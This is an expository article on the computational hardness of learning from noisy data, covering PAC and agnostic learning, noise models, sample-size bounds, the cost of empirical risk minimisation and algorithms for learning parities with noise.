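# The computational hardness of learning from noisy data, and why empirical risk minimisation over expressive classes is hard to speed up

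## Learning from noisy data: the task and the terms

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of how computers learn prediction rules from examples. It dates from a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025), Valiant's paper was novel because it considered together the number of examples a learner needs and the time it takes to turn them into a rule.

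A learning problem can require relatively few examples but a great deal of computing time. Sixty thousand examples, many of them mislabelled, are enough to pick out a nearly best rule from 2^100 candidates, yet for many families of rules nobody knows how to find that rule in a feasible time. Much of this difficulty comes from wrong labels. Some families that a computer learns quickly from clean data appear to become intractable when some of the labels are wrong, although the number of examples required grows only moderately.

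### Examples, rules and errors

An example is an input paired with a label. A spam filter, for instance, might record whether each email has a link, comes from a stranger, and has an attachment. Three binary digits then describe an email, so 110 is a message from a stranger with a link and no attachment. The label is 1 for spam and 0 for anything else. A hypothesis, or rule, assigns a label to every possible input, and the hypothesis class H is the set of rules from which the learner tries to find the best. Here H could be the class of conjunctions, which are rules that require every listed condition to hold, such as "spam if it has a link and comes from a stranger".

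The examples come independently from a fixed probability distribution that the learner does not know. A rule's true error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from that distribution. Its training error is the fraction of the m training examples that it mislabels. The learner can compute only the training error, so the obvious strategy is to choose the rule in H that minimises it, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The benchmark for the chosen rule is OPT, the lowest true error of any rule in H.

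Valiant's model is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a name that Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, traces to a 1988 paper by Angluin and Laird. The model assumes that some rule in the class labels every input correctly. A learner succeeds if, for every distribution and every choice of two small numbers ε and δ, it has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a rule whose true error is at most ε. The δ allows for an unlucky sample, such as one in which the same email appears repeatedly, and the ε allows for rare inputs that the sample missed.

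Two emails with the same three digits may deserve different labels, and then no rule over those digits is right about both. Agnostic learning therefore does not assume that a perfect rule exists. The labels may arise in any way, and the learner must reach a true error of at most OPT + ε. David Haussler set out the statistical side of this model in 1992. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie studied the computing time in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994), and chose the word "agnostic" because a designer may know nothing in advance about the process behind the labels.

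### Three kinds of noise

Some models assume that a true rule exists but that something corrupts its labels, which puts them between assuming a perfect rule and assuming nothing. Suppose an email is spam exactly when it has a link and comes from a stranger, and the eight possible emails are equally common. The table gives the chance that each email's label is flipped under three models with a noise level η of 1/4. The Massart and adversarial columns each show one of the many choices those models permit.

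| Email (link, stranger, attachment) | True label | Random classification noise | Massart noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird introduced, flips every label independently with the same probability η, below 1/2. It is the mildest of the three because it changes every rule's error in the same way. If a rule disagrees with the true one on a fraction d of emails, its error on noisy data is η + (1 − 2η)d. With η = 1/4, the true rule has error 1/4, and the rule "never spam", which is wrong about two emails in eight, has error 3/8. The noise shrinks the differences between rules' errors but preserves their order, and a learner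 that knows η can recover d by subtracting η from the noisy error and dividing by 1 − 2η.

Under Massart noise, the flipping probability may depend on the input but never exceeds η. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) presents this as the more realistic model, since cases that are hard to judge are mislabelled more often. In an equivalent description, which *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) credits to Robert Sloan, an adversary controls a randomly chosen η fraction of the labels and may flip each one or leave it. The true rule is still the best, because every label is right more often than wrong, but the single correction no longer works. In the table, "never spam" now has error 3/16, while a rule that disagrees with the truth equally often, but on two of the noiseless emails, would have error 5/16. The right correction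 therefore depends on where the noise falls, which the learner may not know.

In the Massart column, OPT is 1/16, the average flipping probability, while η is 1/4. Under random noise the two are equal. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for learning halfspaces (rules that label a point by which side of a hyperplane it lies on) under Massart noise. This answered a question that had been open since 1988. The algorithm guarantees an error of η + ε, which can be well above OPT.

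Adversarial noise is another way to describe the agnostic model, with an adversary that can corrupt any fraction of the labels, wherever it likes. In the last column it has flipped the labels on the two kinds of spam, a quarter of the total, so the learner sees no spam at all. "Never spam" now has error 0 and the original rule has error 1/4, and no amount of data will recover the original. An agnostic learner only has to match the best rule for the corrupted labels, which is easy here. With thousands of features, though, an adversary can arrange the labels so that picking the best rule amounts to solving a hard combinatorial problem. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) notes that, for halfspaces under arbitrary input distributions, even finding a rule slightly better than guessing is believed to be beyond efficient algorithms.

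### How many examples are enough

For a finite class, the number of examples that ERM needs has a short formula, which holds under every one of these noise models:

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

With that many examples, ERM has true error at most OPT + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) has three steps.

If a rule is fixed before the data arrive, its training error is an average of m independent zeros and ones whose expected value is its true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages differ from their expected values, implies that the training and true errors differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2·exp(−mε²/2).

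A guarantee for one rule is not enough, however, because the rule ERM selects depends on the data. In *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers*, Simeone (2018) warns against relying on the law of large numbers here, because it makes each rule's training error accurate in the long run, whereas ERM requires all of them to be accurate at once. Among 2^100 rules that labelled emails by coin flips, a great many would fit any twenty examples perfectly by luck. The second step therefore adds up the failure probabilities of all the rules. The chance that any of them has a misleading training error is at most 2|H|·exp(−mε²/2), and setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

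If every rule's training error is within ε/2 of its true error, then the rule that ERM returns has true error at most OPT + ε. Its true error is at most its training error plus ε/2. Because ERM minimises training error, its training error is no larger than that of the best rule in the class, which is at most OPT + ε/2.

The data requirement depends on the class size only through its logarithm, so it grows with the number of bits needed to name a rule. For |H| = 2^100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, ln(2|H|/δ) is about 74.6, and the formula gives roughly 60,000 examples. Doubling the class adds only about 555 more. If some rule were known to fit perfectly, a sharper bound, (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε, would reduce the requirement to about 1,500. Allowing for arbitrary noise therefore multiplies the data requirement by about forty in this case, a substantial but manageable increase.

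Infinite classes, such as halfspaces with real-valued weights, have to be counted differently. In practice, a computer stores each weight in, say, 64 bits, so a class with d weights has at most 2^(64d) members. The exact theory replaces ln|H| with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling. For halfspaces in n dimensions, it is n + 1. Up to constant factors, this dimension also gives the number of examples that every learner must have, so the upper and lower bounds on data nearly match, unlike most of those on time.

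### The gap between data and time

The formula gives no method for finding the rule with the fewest training errors. Trying every rule always works, but 2^100 rules means about 10^30 checks, each a pass over the 60,000 examples. At a billion passes a second, this would take about 40 trillion years. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David make the same point with the class of all C++ programs at most 1,000 bits long, which needs a modest amount of data but a search over 2^1000 programs.

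A problem can be easy even if one method of solving it is slow. For example, there are about 3^n conjunctions over n yes-or-no features, since each feature may appear, appear negated or be absent, but with clean data there is no need to try them all. The elimination algorithm starts with every condition and its negation, and for each spam email it removes the conditions that the email fails. In the running example, the spam emails 110 and 111 leave only "has a link" and "from a stranger", which together form the true rule. The running time is proportional to n times m.

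A single wrong label can make this algorithm fail. If 000 arrives marked as spam, the algorithm strikes out both of the surviving conditions and is left with an empty list, which classifies every email as spam. For random classification noise, Angluin and Laird gave an efficient algorithm that learns conjunctions at every noise rate below 1/2. For adversarial labels, no polynomial-time algorithm is known. The fastest algorithm Servedio reports takes time of order n^(c√n) for fixed ε and some constant c, which is far below 3^n but still far from practical. Because an algorithm can be much faster than exhaustive search and still be too slow to use, any claim that a learning problem is hard has to state how much of a speed-up it rules out.

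### What it means for a problem to be hard

In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem. For learning, size means the number of features n together with 1/ε and 1/δ. The number of examples would be a poor measure because a learner can ignore surplus data. The definition concerns growth, so it applies to a sequence of classes, one for each n. Trying every rule in a single finite class takes a fixed time per example, even if that time is very long, but this method becomes inefficient when the number of rules grows like 2^n.

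NP is the set of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. The problem "Does some rule in H make at most k errors on these data?" is in NP whenever the rules are short to write down and quick to apply. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Researchers prove that a problem is NP-hard with a reduction, a fast procedure that translates each instance of a problem already known to be NP-hard into an instance of the new problem, so that solving the new instance also solves the original.

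No one has proved that NP-hard problems lack efficient algorithms. This is the open question of P versus NP, where P is the set of problems solvable in polynomial time. If P equalled NP, a computer could answer the question about k errors efficiently, use the answers to build the rule itself, and so carry out ERM in polynomial time for every class of this kind. Any proof that such learning is hard for all algorithms must therefore assume at least that P differs from NP. The results are conditional lower bounds. They show that a fast algorithm for this learning problem would give a fast algorithm for another problem that people have good reason to think has none. Unconditional bounds exist for restricted kinds of algorithm, such as those with access only to averages over the data.

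The assumptions differ in strength. NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, but these may be rare and contrived. Average-case hardness is the stronger claim that efficient algorithms fail on instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. Cryptography depends on average-case hardness, because a cipher that was hard to break for only a few unusual keys would be useless. Nobody has derived average-case hardness from P ≠ NP. Recovering a parity (whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd) from random inputs with noisy labels is an average-case problem.

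### Proper and improper learning

Hardness results based on worst-case assumptions tend to apply to proper learners, which must output a rule from the class H. An improper learner may output any rule that is quick to apply, so a lower bound for proper learners may not apply to improper ones at all. The standard example is noise-free and uses 3-term DNF formulas, which are rules of the form "A or B or C" where A, B and C are conjunctions.

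Servedio works through a reduction from graph colouring to show that proper learning of these rules is hard. Given a network of n points joined by edges, it is NP-hard to decide whether three colours suffice to give the two ends of every edge different colours. The reduction translates the network into examples with n features. Each point i becomes a positive example with a 0 in place i and 1s elsewhere. Each edge between i and j becomes a negative example with 0s in places i and j and 1s elsewhere.

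A valid colouring gives a 3-term formula that fits the examples. The formula has one term per colour, which requires a 1 in the place of every point that does not have that colour. Each point's example satisfies the term for its colour. An edge's example satisfies no term, because at least one end of the edge lacks the term's colour, and the example has a 0 in that place, where the term requires a 1. Conversely, any 3-term formula that fits the examples gives a valid colouring, in which each point is coloured by a term that its example satisfies. If two joined points shared a term, that term could not mention either place or contain any negated feature, so the edge's example would satisfy it too and the formula would misclassify that example as positive.

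We can run a proper learner on random draws from this list of examples, with ε smaller than one over the length of the list. A single mistake would push the error above ε, so if a colouring exists, the learner must, with high probability, output a formula that fits every example. Checking the output against the list then shows, with high probability, whether the network has a colouring. An efficient proper learner would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in randomised polynomial time. This would imply RP = NP, which theorists do not believe.

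An improper learner can avoid this obstacle. By the distributive law, "A or B or C" is the same rule as a long conjunction of small clauses "u or v or w", with u taken from A, v from B and w from C. There are at most (2n)³ such clauses. The learner treats each clause as a new feature and runs the elimination algorithm over these features, which produces an accurate predictor in polynomial time. This takes on the order of n³ examples, whereas the original class needed on the order of n.

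The reduction is consistent with this, because the larger class fits the translated examples for any network. The conjunction of the clauses "place i or place j", one for each edge, labels every example correctly whether or not three colours suffice. Successful prediction therefore does not show whether the network can be three-coloured, and the hardness comes from having to write the answer in a prescribed form.

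Users who want good predictions seldom care what form the predictor takes, so hardness results for improper learners are more informative than those for proper learners. They are also harder to prove, because they must cover every predictor that can be evaluated quickly. (Without the speed condition, a learner could count as fast by outputting the raw data with instructions to do the search later.) A rule in a prescribed form can encode the solution to a puzzle, as the three terms encoded three colours, but with an arbitrary predictor a reduction can use only the predictions. Hardness results for improper learners therefore usually rest on average-case assumptions, many of them from cryptography.

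## How the running time of ERM depends on the number of hypotheses

The simplest way to carry out ERM is enumeration, which tries every rule in H. With m training examples, this takes m·|H| evaluations, each applying one rule to one example. Since m needs to grow only with the logarithm of |H|, the factor |H| accounts for nearly all of the running time.

### The exponent γ

We can compare other algorithms with enumeration by writing their running times as |H|^γ, ignoring factors that are polynomial in m, the number of features n and 1/ε. Enumeration has γ = 1, and a quadratic speed-up gives γ = 1/2. If an algorithm's running time is polynomial in log|H|, its γ falls towards 0 as the class grows. The table shows how γ affects the running time on a machine that tests a billion rules a second, each on the whole training set.

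| γ | Time for 2^100 rules | Time for 2^200 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 trillion years | 5 × 10^43 years |
| 1/2 | 13 days | 40 trillion years |
| 1/4 | 0.03 seconds | 13 days |

Halving γ lets the learner handle rules with descriptions twice as long in the same time. That can matter a great deal in practice, but the running time is still exponential in the description length as long as γ stays above some positive constant. Even if γ tends to 0, the algorithm may not be efficient. For the n^(c√n) method for conjunctions with adversarial labels, γ tends to 0 because √n·log n grows more slowly than n, but the running time still grows faster than every polynomial.

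### When the learner can only test hypotheses

Enumeration is close to the best possible method for a learner that can only pick any rule and any example and check whether the rule labels the example correctly. Suppose that one of N rules, chosen uniformly at random, is right on each example with probability 1 − η, and the others are right with probability 1/2, all independently. This happens when the class consists of N random functions and one of them generates the labels, with random classification noise.

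The proof that the learner needs on the order of N evaluations begins by making its task easier. The first time it tests a rule, tell it for free whether that rule is the good one. A test of any other rule is then a fair coin flip, which carries no information about where the good rule is, so all the untested rules remain equally likely. After k rules, the learner has found the good one with probability k/N. If it has not, a guess among the remaining N − k rules succeeds with probability 1/(N − k). The total chance of success is

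k/N + (1 − k/N) · 1/(N − k) = (k + 1)/N

To succeed with probability 2/3, a learner must therefore test at least 2N/3 − 1 rules. This holds for any order of testing, including a random one.

Without the free hint, noise further increases the number of evaluations needed, because one evaluation is only weak evidence of whether a rule is good. Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, study an equivalent problem with coins. A bag holds mostly light coins and a small fraction α of heavy ones, which land heads more often, and a player must find a heavy coin in as few flips as possible. They restate a theorem by Malloy and colleagues that any reliable procedure needs on the order of 1/(α·KL) flips, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how well an average flip distinguishes the two kinds of coin. If coins stand for rules and flips for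 evaluations, α = 1/N corresponds to one good rule among N.

With N = 2^40 rules, or about 1.1 trillion, and η = 0.4, the good rule is right 60% of the time. The divergence is ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020, and its reciprocal is about 49. The bound is then 49N, or 5 × 10^13 evaluations, up to a constant factor. This would take 15 hours at a billion evaluations a second. Plain enumeration tests every rule on every example. The good rule's error is 0.1 lower than every other rule's, and with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 the sample-size formula gives about 6,600 examples. Enumeration therefore takes 7 × 10^15 evaluations, or 84 days at the same speed.

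Most of that difference comes from continuing to test bad rules. A learner can drop a rule once its record looks like chance, which usually happens long before 6,600 examples. Jamieson and colleagues show that adaptive methods of this kind need on the order of log(1/δ)/(α·gap²) flips, where the gap is the difference between the two coins' chances of heads. Any method that flips every coin equally often needs about log(1/α) times as many. Adaptive testing therefore saves a factor of about log N, which leaves γ at 1. If the coins can have many different biases instead of two, *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (2012) cites a lower bound of order (n/ε²)·log(1/δ) tosses for the least favourable mix of n coins, which is again proportional to the number of candidates.

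The black-box bound needs no unproved assumption. Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt (2017) point out in *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization* that lower bounds of this type are usually unconditional but cover only a limited class of algorithms. A real learner also has the formula or program that defines each rule, and may be able to use it to run faster. N random functions have no such formula, and just writing them down would take time proportional to N.

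The proof also assumes that the good rule is equally likely to be any of the N. This is often untrue of computer programs, and Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) make use of that in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*. They show training examples to a pretrained language model, ask it to propose programs, run each proposal on held-out examples and keep the best. With 200 correctly labelled examples, this often recovered the exact rule in tasks that included variants of parity and testing whether a number is prime. If each proposal is right with probability p, the expected number of trials is 1/p, whatever the size of the class. But if the rule is drawn uniformly from all programs of a given length, no way of proposing candidates could keep p high.

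### Quantum search

Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm lets a quantum computer find the one rule among N that passes a black-box test, using about √N steps. The machine starts in a superposition of all N rules, each with an amplitude of 1/√N. The probability of observing a rule is the square of its amplitude, so a measurement at this point would return a random rule. Each step flips the sign of the passing rule's amplitude, then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. Early on, each step adds about 2/√N to the passing rule's amplitude. After roughly (π/4)√N steps, that amplitude is close to 1, and a measurement almost certainly returns the passing rule.

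In the example with 2^40 rules, the test could be whether a rule's training error is below 45%. With 6,600 examples, this test very probably separates the good rule from all the others. Quantum search takes about 820,000 steps. Each step needs 6,600 evaluations, so the total is about 5 billion, compared with 7 × 10^15 for enumeration. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can search a black box in fewer than order √N steps, so quantum search can reduce γ to 1/2 but no lower.

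### When ERM costs nothing

Suppose a learner has an oracle that performs ERM in a single step. If the examples come independently from a fixed distribution, the learner only has to collect on the order of log N examples and call the oracle once, so the difficulty of learning lies entirely in building the oracle. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) asked how much the oracle would help if an adversary chose the data.

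In their online setting, learning proceeds in rounds. The learner picks one of N rules, the adversary reveals an example, and the learner incurs that rule's loss, a number between 0 and 1. Regret is the learner's average loss minus that of the best single rule in hindsight. The standard algorithm, multiplicative weights, keeps a weight for each rule and reduces it when the rule does badly. It needs only about log N rounds to make the regret small, but it must update N weights in each round.

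Hazan and Koren give the learner two oracles, procedures it can call in one step. One returns the loss of any rule on any example. The other performs ERM by returning the rule with the lowest total loss on a weighted list of examples. They prove that with N rules, a running time of √N is necessary and sufficient for small regret, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof that √N is necessary uses N = n² rules, divided into n groups of n, with one good rule chosen at random in each group. Each rule has its own example. A good rule has loss 0 on its own example and on those of the good rules in earlier groups, and all other losses are 1. The adversary presents the good rules' examples in order, starting with the first group. The good rule of the last group never incurs a loss, so the learner ought to use it from the start.

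ERM on the examples seen so far returns the good rule of the latest group, which fails on the next round. The learner could add unseen examples to the list, but for any list, some rule whose own example is on it is a correct answer. The oracle therefore need not return a good rule from a later group unless the learner has already guessed it. The learner can either search a later group by evaluating its rules directly, which takes on the order of √N evaluations by an argument like the one for the black box, or incur losses for √N rounds. The proof gives a lower bound of √N/4 steps, or about 260,000 for N = 2^40, and a modified construction extends the result to binary classification.

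Their matching algorithm samples about √N rules at random and competes with the best of them, while also tracking the rules that ERM returns over the rounds. With high probability, the sample contains one of the last √N rules to hold the lead. Once that rule has lost the lead for good, fewer than √N leaders remain, and the algorithm can track them with little computation.

The running time in the lower bound includes the length of each ERM query as well as the call itself. In comments on Hazan and Koren's paper, the complexity theorist Oded Goldreich noted that it is unclear whether the bound still holds if only the number of calls is counted. The bound also assumes that the learner does not know the adversary's examples in advance. If the learner knows all T inputs beforehand, but not their labels, a method by Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir achieves a total regret of order √(T log N) with two ERM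 calls per round. The regret per round is then negligible once T is much larger than log N.

Even then, a learner that can only make ERM calls may make far more mistakes than one that can inspect the class. When some rule in a class of N fits every label, a learner that can inspect the class can predict with the majority of the rules that still fit, and so make at most log₂N mistakes. Wu (2026), in *The Complexity of Oracle-Efficient Realizable Transductive Learning*, proves that a learner limited to polynomially many ERM calls makes on the order of √(T log N) mistakes on T inputs in the worst case, even with unlimited computation between calls. With a million inputs and 2^1000 rules, that is about 32,000 mistakes, up to a constant factor, compared with at most 1,000 for the learner that can inspect the class. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) proves that if the inputs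 are not known in advance, a learner with any finite number of ERM calls can still make on the order of 2^d mistakes, where d is the number that an unrestricted learner can guarantee.

### Structure that makes ERM fast

The black-box proof works because testing one rule reveals nothing about the others, but in most classes that people use, a single test gives some information about many rules.

In linear regression, the learner chooses d weights to minimise the total squared error. With 64 bits per weight there are 2^(64d) candidates, yet standard linear algebra finds the best weights in about m·d² steps. For d = 100, that is 10,000 steps per example for a class of 2^6400 rules. Squared error is convex, meaning that the loss at the midpoint between two settings of the weights is at most the average of their losses. The learner can therefore use the slope at one setting to rule out everything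 on the uphill side, which is at least as bad. Testing a central setting rules out a fixed fraction of the candidates, so the number of tests grows only with log|H|. ERM can also be done in polynomial time with other convex losses, such as the logistic loss.

The number of misclassified examples is not a convex function of the weights. It stays constant while the weights change a little and jumps when an example crosses the boundary, so its slope is usually zero and doesn't show how to change the weights to reduce errors. A learner can minimise a convex loss instead, but the rule with the lowest convex loss may make many more errors than the best rule in the class.

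Parities have a different kind of structure. A parity over n bits is an unknown list of n zeros and ones, with a 1 for each input bit that the rule uses, and every correctly labelled example is a linear equation in those unknowns. Suppose n = 3, and the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have labels 1, 0 and 0. Counting modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0, the equations are

s₁ + s₂ = 1
s₂ + s₃ = 0
s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

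Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 1, and the first gives s₁ = 0, so the rule is the parity of the last two bits. Each new independent equation halves the number of parities that fit, and Gaussian elimination solves the system in about n³ steps. For n = 100, that is about a million steps to find one rule among 2^100. Elimination works by adding equations together, so one wrong label makes every sum that includes it wrong. The best known algorithms for noisy parities, which the next section covers, are faster than enumeration but much slower than elimination.

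### Counting labellings instead of rules

Two rules that label all m training points in the same way have the same training error, so the learner needs to test only one of them. For halfspaces in a few dimensions, this leaves relatively few rules to test. If no three of m points in the plane lie on a line, halfspaces can label them in m² − m + 2 ways. This is 14 of the 16 possible labellings for four points, and about a million of the 2^1000 for a thousand points. In d dimensions the number of labellings grows like m^d.

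In the plane, the learner only needs to try lines through two of the points. Any line that separates the points can slide until it touches one of them, then rotate about that point until it touches another. No point crosses the line on the way, so every labelling corresponds to a line through two points. For each pair, the learner draws the line, counts the errors on the remaining points for both choices of the positive side, and keeps the best result. It can count the two points on the line as correct, because a slight shift of the line puts each on its correct side. A thousand points give 499,500 pairs, so checking each line against every point takes about 500 million evaluations. This finds the halfspace with the fewest errors, whatever the noise. With m points in d dimensions, the learner tries every set of d points, which takes m^O(d) time.

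*Understanding Machine Learning* uses the same idea for axis-aligned rectangles, which label a point positive if each of its n coordinates lies within a chosen range. At most 2n of the m examples determine the rectangle, two for each coordinate, so a search over subsets of that size finds the best rectangle in m^O(n) time.

By Sauer's lemma, a class with Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension v can label t points in at most about t^v ways. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026), in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, use this bound to limit how many label sequences an online learner must track. The standard method for adversarial labels runs a separate predictor for every possible pattern of mistakes, and many of the resulting label sequences could not come from any rule in the class. Their algorithm drops these sequences in each round, which leaves at most about t^v after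 t rounds. Over T rounds it makes at most on the order of T^(v+1) oracle queries. In the earlier bound, the exponent was exponential in the Littlestone dimension (the smallest number of mistakes that an unrestricted learner can guarantee not to exceed when some rule fits every label).

Counting labellings also removes an ambiguity in γ. Storing each weight to more decimal places makes |H| larger and γ smaller without making any algorithm faster, so for classes with real-valued parameters it is better to define |H| as the number of distinct labellings of the training set. By that measure, the m^O(d) search for halfspaces is roughly enumeration with the duplicates removed, and its γ is close to 1 when d is large. With a thousand points in 100 dimensions, the search has more than 10^139 sets of points to try. The section on quadratic-time barriers gives evidence that m^O(d) cannot be improved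 much in the worst case.

### Why richer classes are usually harder to search

As classes become more expressive, the shortcuts tend to disappear. With clean data, a conjunction is easy to learn because each positive example rules out the conditions it fails. If the rule is instead an "or" of three conjunctions, a positive example shows only that at least one of them holds. The learner has to decide which examples belong to which conjunction, and this choice encodes graph colouring in the reduction for 3-term DNF. Adding a second layer of weights to a linear model also removes a shortcut, because the output then depends on products of weights and the squared error is no longer convex. In a general programming language, changing one character can alter a program's output on every input, so testing one program may reveal very little about similar ones. At the extreme, a class of random functions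 has no structure to exploit, and the black-box bound applies in full.

This is only a tendency, because adding rules can also make it easier to find one that fits. This happened with 3-term DNF, where moving to a larger class of conjunctions made clean data easy to fit. For the class of all rules on n bits, ERM is trivial because it can give each input the majority of its training labels. But there are 2^(2^n) such rules, so the sample-size formula gives a requirement on the order of 2^n examples, and the fitted rule is no use for predicting the labels of inputs that the learner has not seen. Very large neural networks are also often easy to fit to their training data (see the section on training in practice).

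A weaker claim does hold for every class: enlarging it never makes it easier to learn if the learner is improper, meaning that it can output a rule of any form. An improper learner that reaches an error of OPT + ε for the larger class does at least as well against the best rule in any smaller class inside it, because adding rules cannot raise OPT. The larger class may still have a lower γ, because γ compares the running time with a larger |H|.

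## Learning parities with noise

Gaussian elimination finds a parity quickly if every label is correct. Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the same task with uniformly random n-bit inputs and random classification noise at rate η.

A modest number of examples is enough to identify the secret parity. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so with η = 0.1 the secret parity has error 0.1 and every other parity has error 1/2. For n = 120, the sample-size formula with ε = 0.4 gives about 1,100 examples, but enumerating all 2^120 parities would take 4 × 10^19 years at a billion a second. Coding theorists call this task decoding a random linear code, where the secret parity is the message and the labels are the output of a noisy channel.

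### How one wrong label spreads

The three-bit example in the last section had inputs 110, 011 and 111 with labels 1, 0 and 0. If we call the labels ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃, elimination computes

s₁ = ℓ₂ + ℓ₃
s₂ = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃
s₃ = ℓ₁ + ℓ₃

and returns the true parity, 011. Suppose the first label arrives as 0 instead of 1. Then s₂ and s₃ both change, and the answer becomes 000, the rule that labels every input 0. This wrong rule fits all three examples perfectly, so there is no sign that anything went wrong.

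With 120 bits, each bit of the answer is typically a sum of about 60 labels. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, prove that a sum of s noisy labels is correct with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s / 2

The proof adds one label at a time. The new sum is correct if the old sum and the new label are both correct or both wrong, and calculating the probability of this gives the formula for s from the formula for s − 1. The bias of the sum is (1 − 2η)^s. With η = 0.1, it is 0.8 for one label, about 0.11 for ten and about 0.0000015 for sixty, so a sum of sixty labels is correct almost exactly half the time.

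Elimination can still succeed if all the labels it uses happen to be correct. A learner can draw 120 linearly independent examples, solve for the parity, and test the answer on a few hundred fresh examples, where the true parity disagrees with about a tenth of the labels and any other parity with about half. All 120 labels are right with probability 0.9^120, or about one in 310,000, so the learner needs about that many attempts on average. In general the number of attempts is (1/(1 − η))^n, so γ = log₂(1/(1 − η)), which is 0.15 at η = 0.1, 0.74 at η = 0.4, and approaches 1 as η approaches 1/2. For small noise rates the number of attempts is roughly e^(ηn). *Toward Quantum Advantage in Learning Parities with Structured Noise* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for elimination methods. If η shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, the method takes polynomial time.

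Even heavy noise is also manageable if it follows a known rule. One such rule is that examples come in groups of three, with at least one correct label in each group. If a label's error is 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, the product of the three errors is always 0. Each error is a linear expression in the secret bits, so every group gives a cubic equation in those bits. A method by Arora and Ge, which Han and colleagues describe, replaces each product of secret bits with a new unknown and solves the resulting linear system by elimination. For n = 120 there are 288,100 unknowns, and the running time is polynomial in n. Independent noise does not guarantee a correct label in each group. At η = 0.1, all three labels are wrong in one group in a thousand on average, and the false equations from those groups make the elimination fail.

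### Adding only a few examples at a time

The BKW algorithm, by Blum and colleagues, exploits a very large supply of examples by looking for a few whose inputs add up to 1000…0. The correct label of that input is the first bit of the secret. Because only a few examples are added, the sum of their noisy labels keeps a usable bias towards that bit.

Suppose n = 120 and η = 0.1. We draw 4 × 2^30 examples, about 4.3 billion, and divide each input into four blocks of 30 bits. We sort the examples into a table by their last block, which has 2^30 possible values. Among the examples that share a value, we pick one at random, add it to each of the others and discard it. Equal blocks cancel, so every sum has zeros in its last block. This step loses at most 2^30 examples, one for each value.

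The algorithm does the same with the third block and then the second. At least 2^30 sums remain, each made from eight original examples and each zero everywhere except in the first block. They are uniformly random over the 2^30 possible values of that block, so the chance that 1000…0 is among them is about 63%. The algorithm chose these combinations without using the labels, so the errors are still independent and the bias formula applies. The summed label has a bias of 0.8^8, or about 0.17, and is right 58% of the time.

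A majority vote over about 650 such sums, each from a fresh batch of examples, gets the bit wrong less than once in 10,000 runs. Rotating the positions of the bits lets the same procedure find the other 119. Instead of searching through 2^120 parities, the procedure makes repeated passes over tables with about 2^30 entries. In this plain form, the whole computation takes about 8 × 10^14 additions of 120-bit strings, or nine days at a billion additions a second.

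At this size and noise rate, Gaussian elimination on samples that happen to be noise-free is much faster still, but it slows down quickly as the noise grows. The table counts additions of 120-bit strings for both methods. For BKW, it gives the lower of the counts for three and four blocks.

| Noise rate η | Repeated elimination | BKW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 × 10^9 | 8 × 10^14 |
| 0.25 | 7 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^18 |
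| 0.4 | 3 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^21 |

In general, the n bits are split into a blocks of b bits each, so ab = n. Each table has about 2^b entries. Each final sum combines 2^(a−1) examples, and the number of votes needed grows as one over the square of the sum's bias, so it is of order (1/(1 − 2η))^(2^a). Adding a block makes the tables smaller but doubles the length of the sums, which squares the number of votes. Blum and colleagues choose a = ½ log₂n and b = 2n/log₂n. Then 2^a is √n, and for any fixed η the number of votes is 2^O(√n), far fewer than the 2^(2n/log₂n) table entries. The total running time is therefore 2^O(n/log n).

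Going by the table size, γ is about 2/log₂n, or 0.2 for a thousand bits and 0.1 for a million. Since γ tends to 0, no positive constant is a lower bound on it for this problem, but it falls so slowly that the running time is only just below exponential.

BKW can also find a secret that involves only the first O(log n · log log n) bits in polynomial time, whereas enumeration takes about n^(log log n) steps. The next section shows that no efficient learner restricted to statistical queries (approximate averages over the data) can learn these parities.

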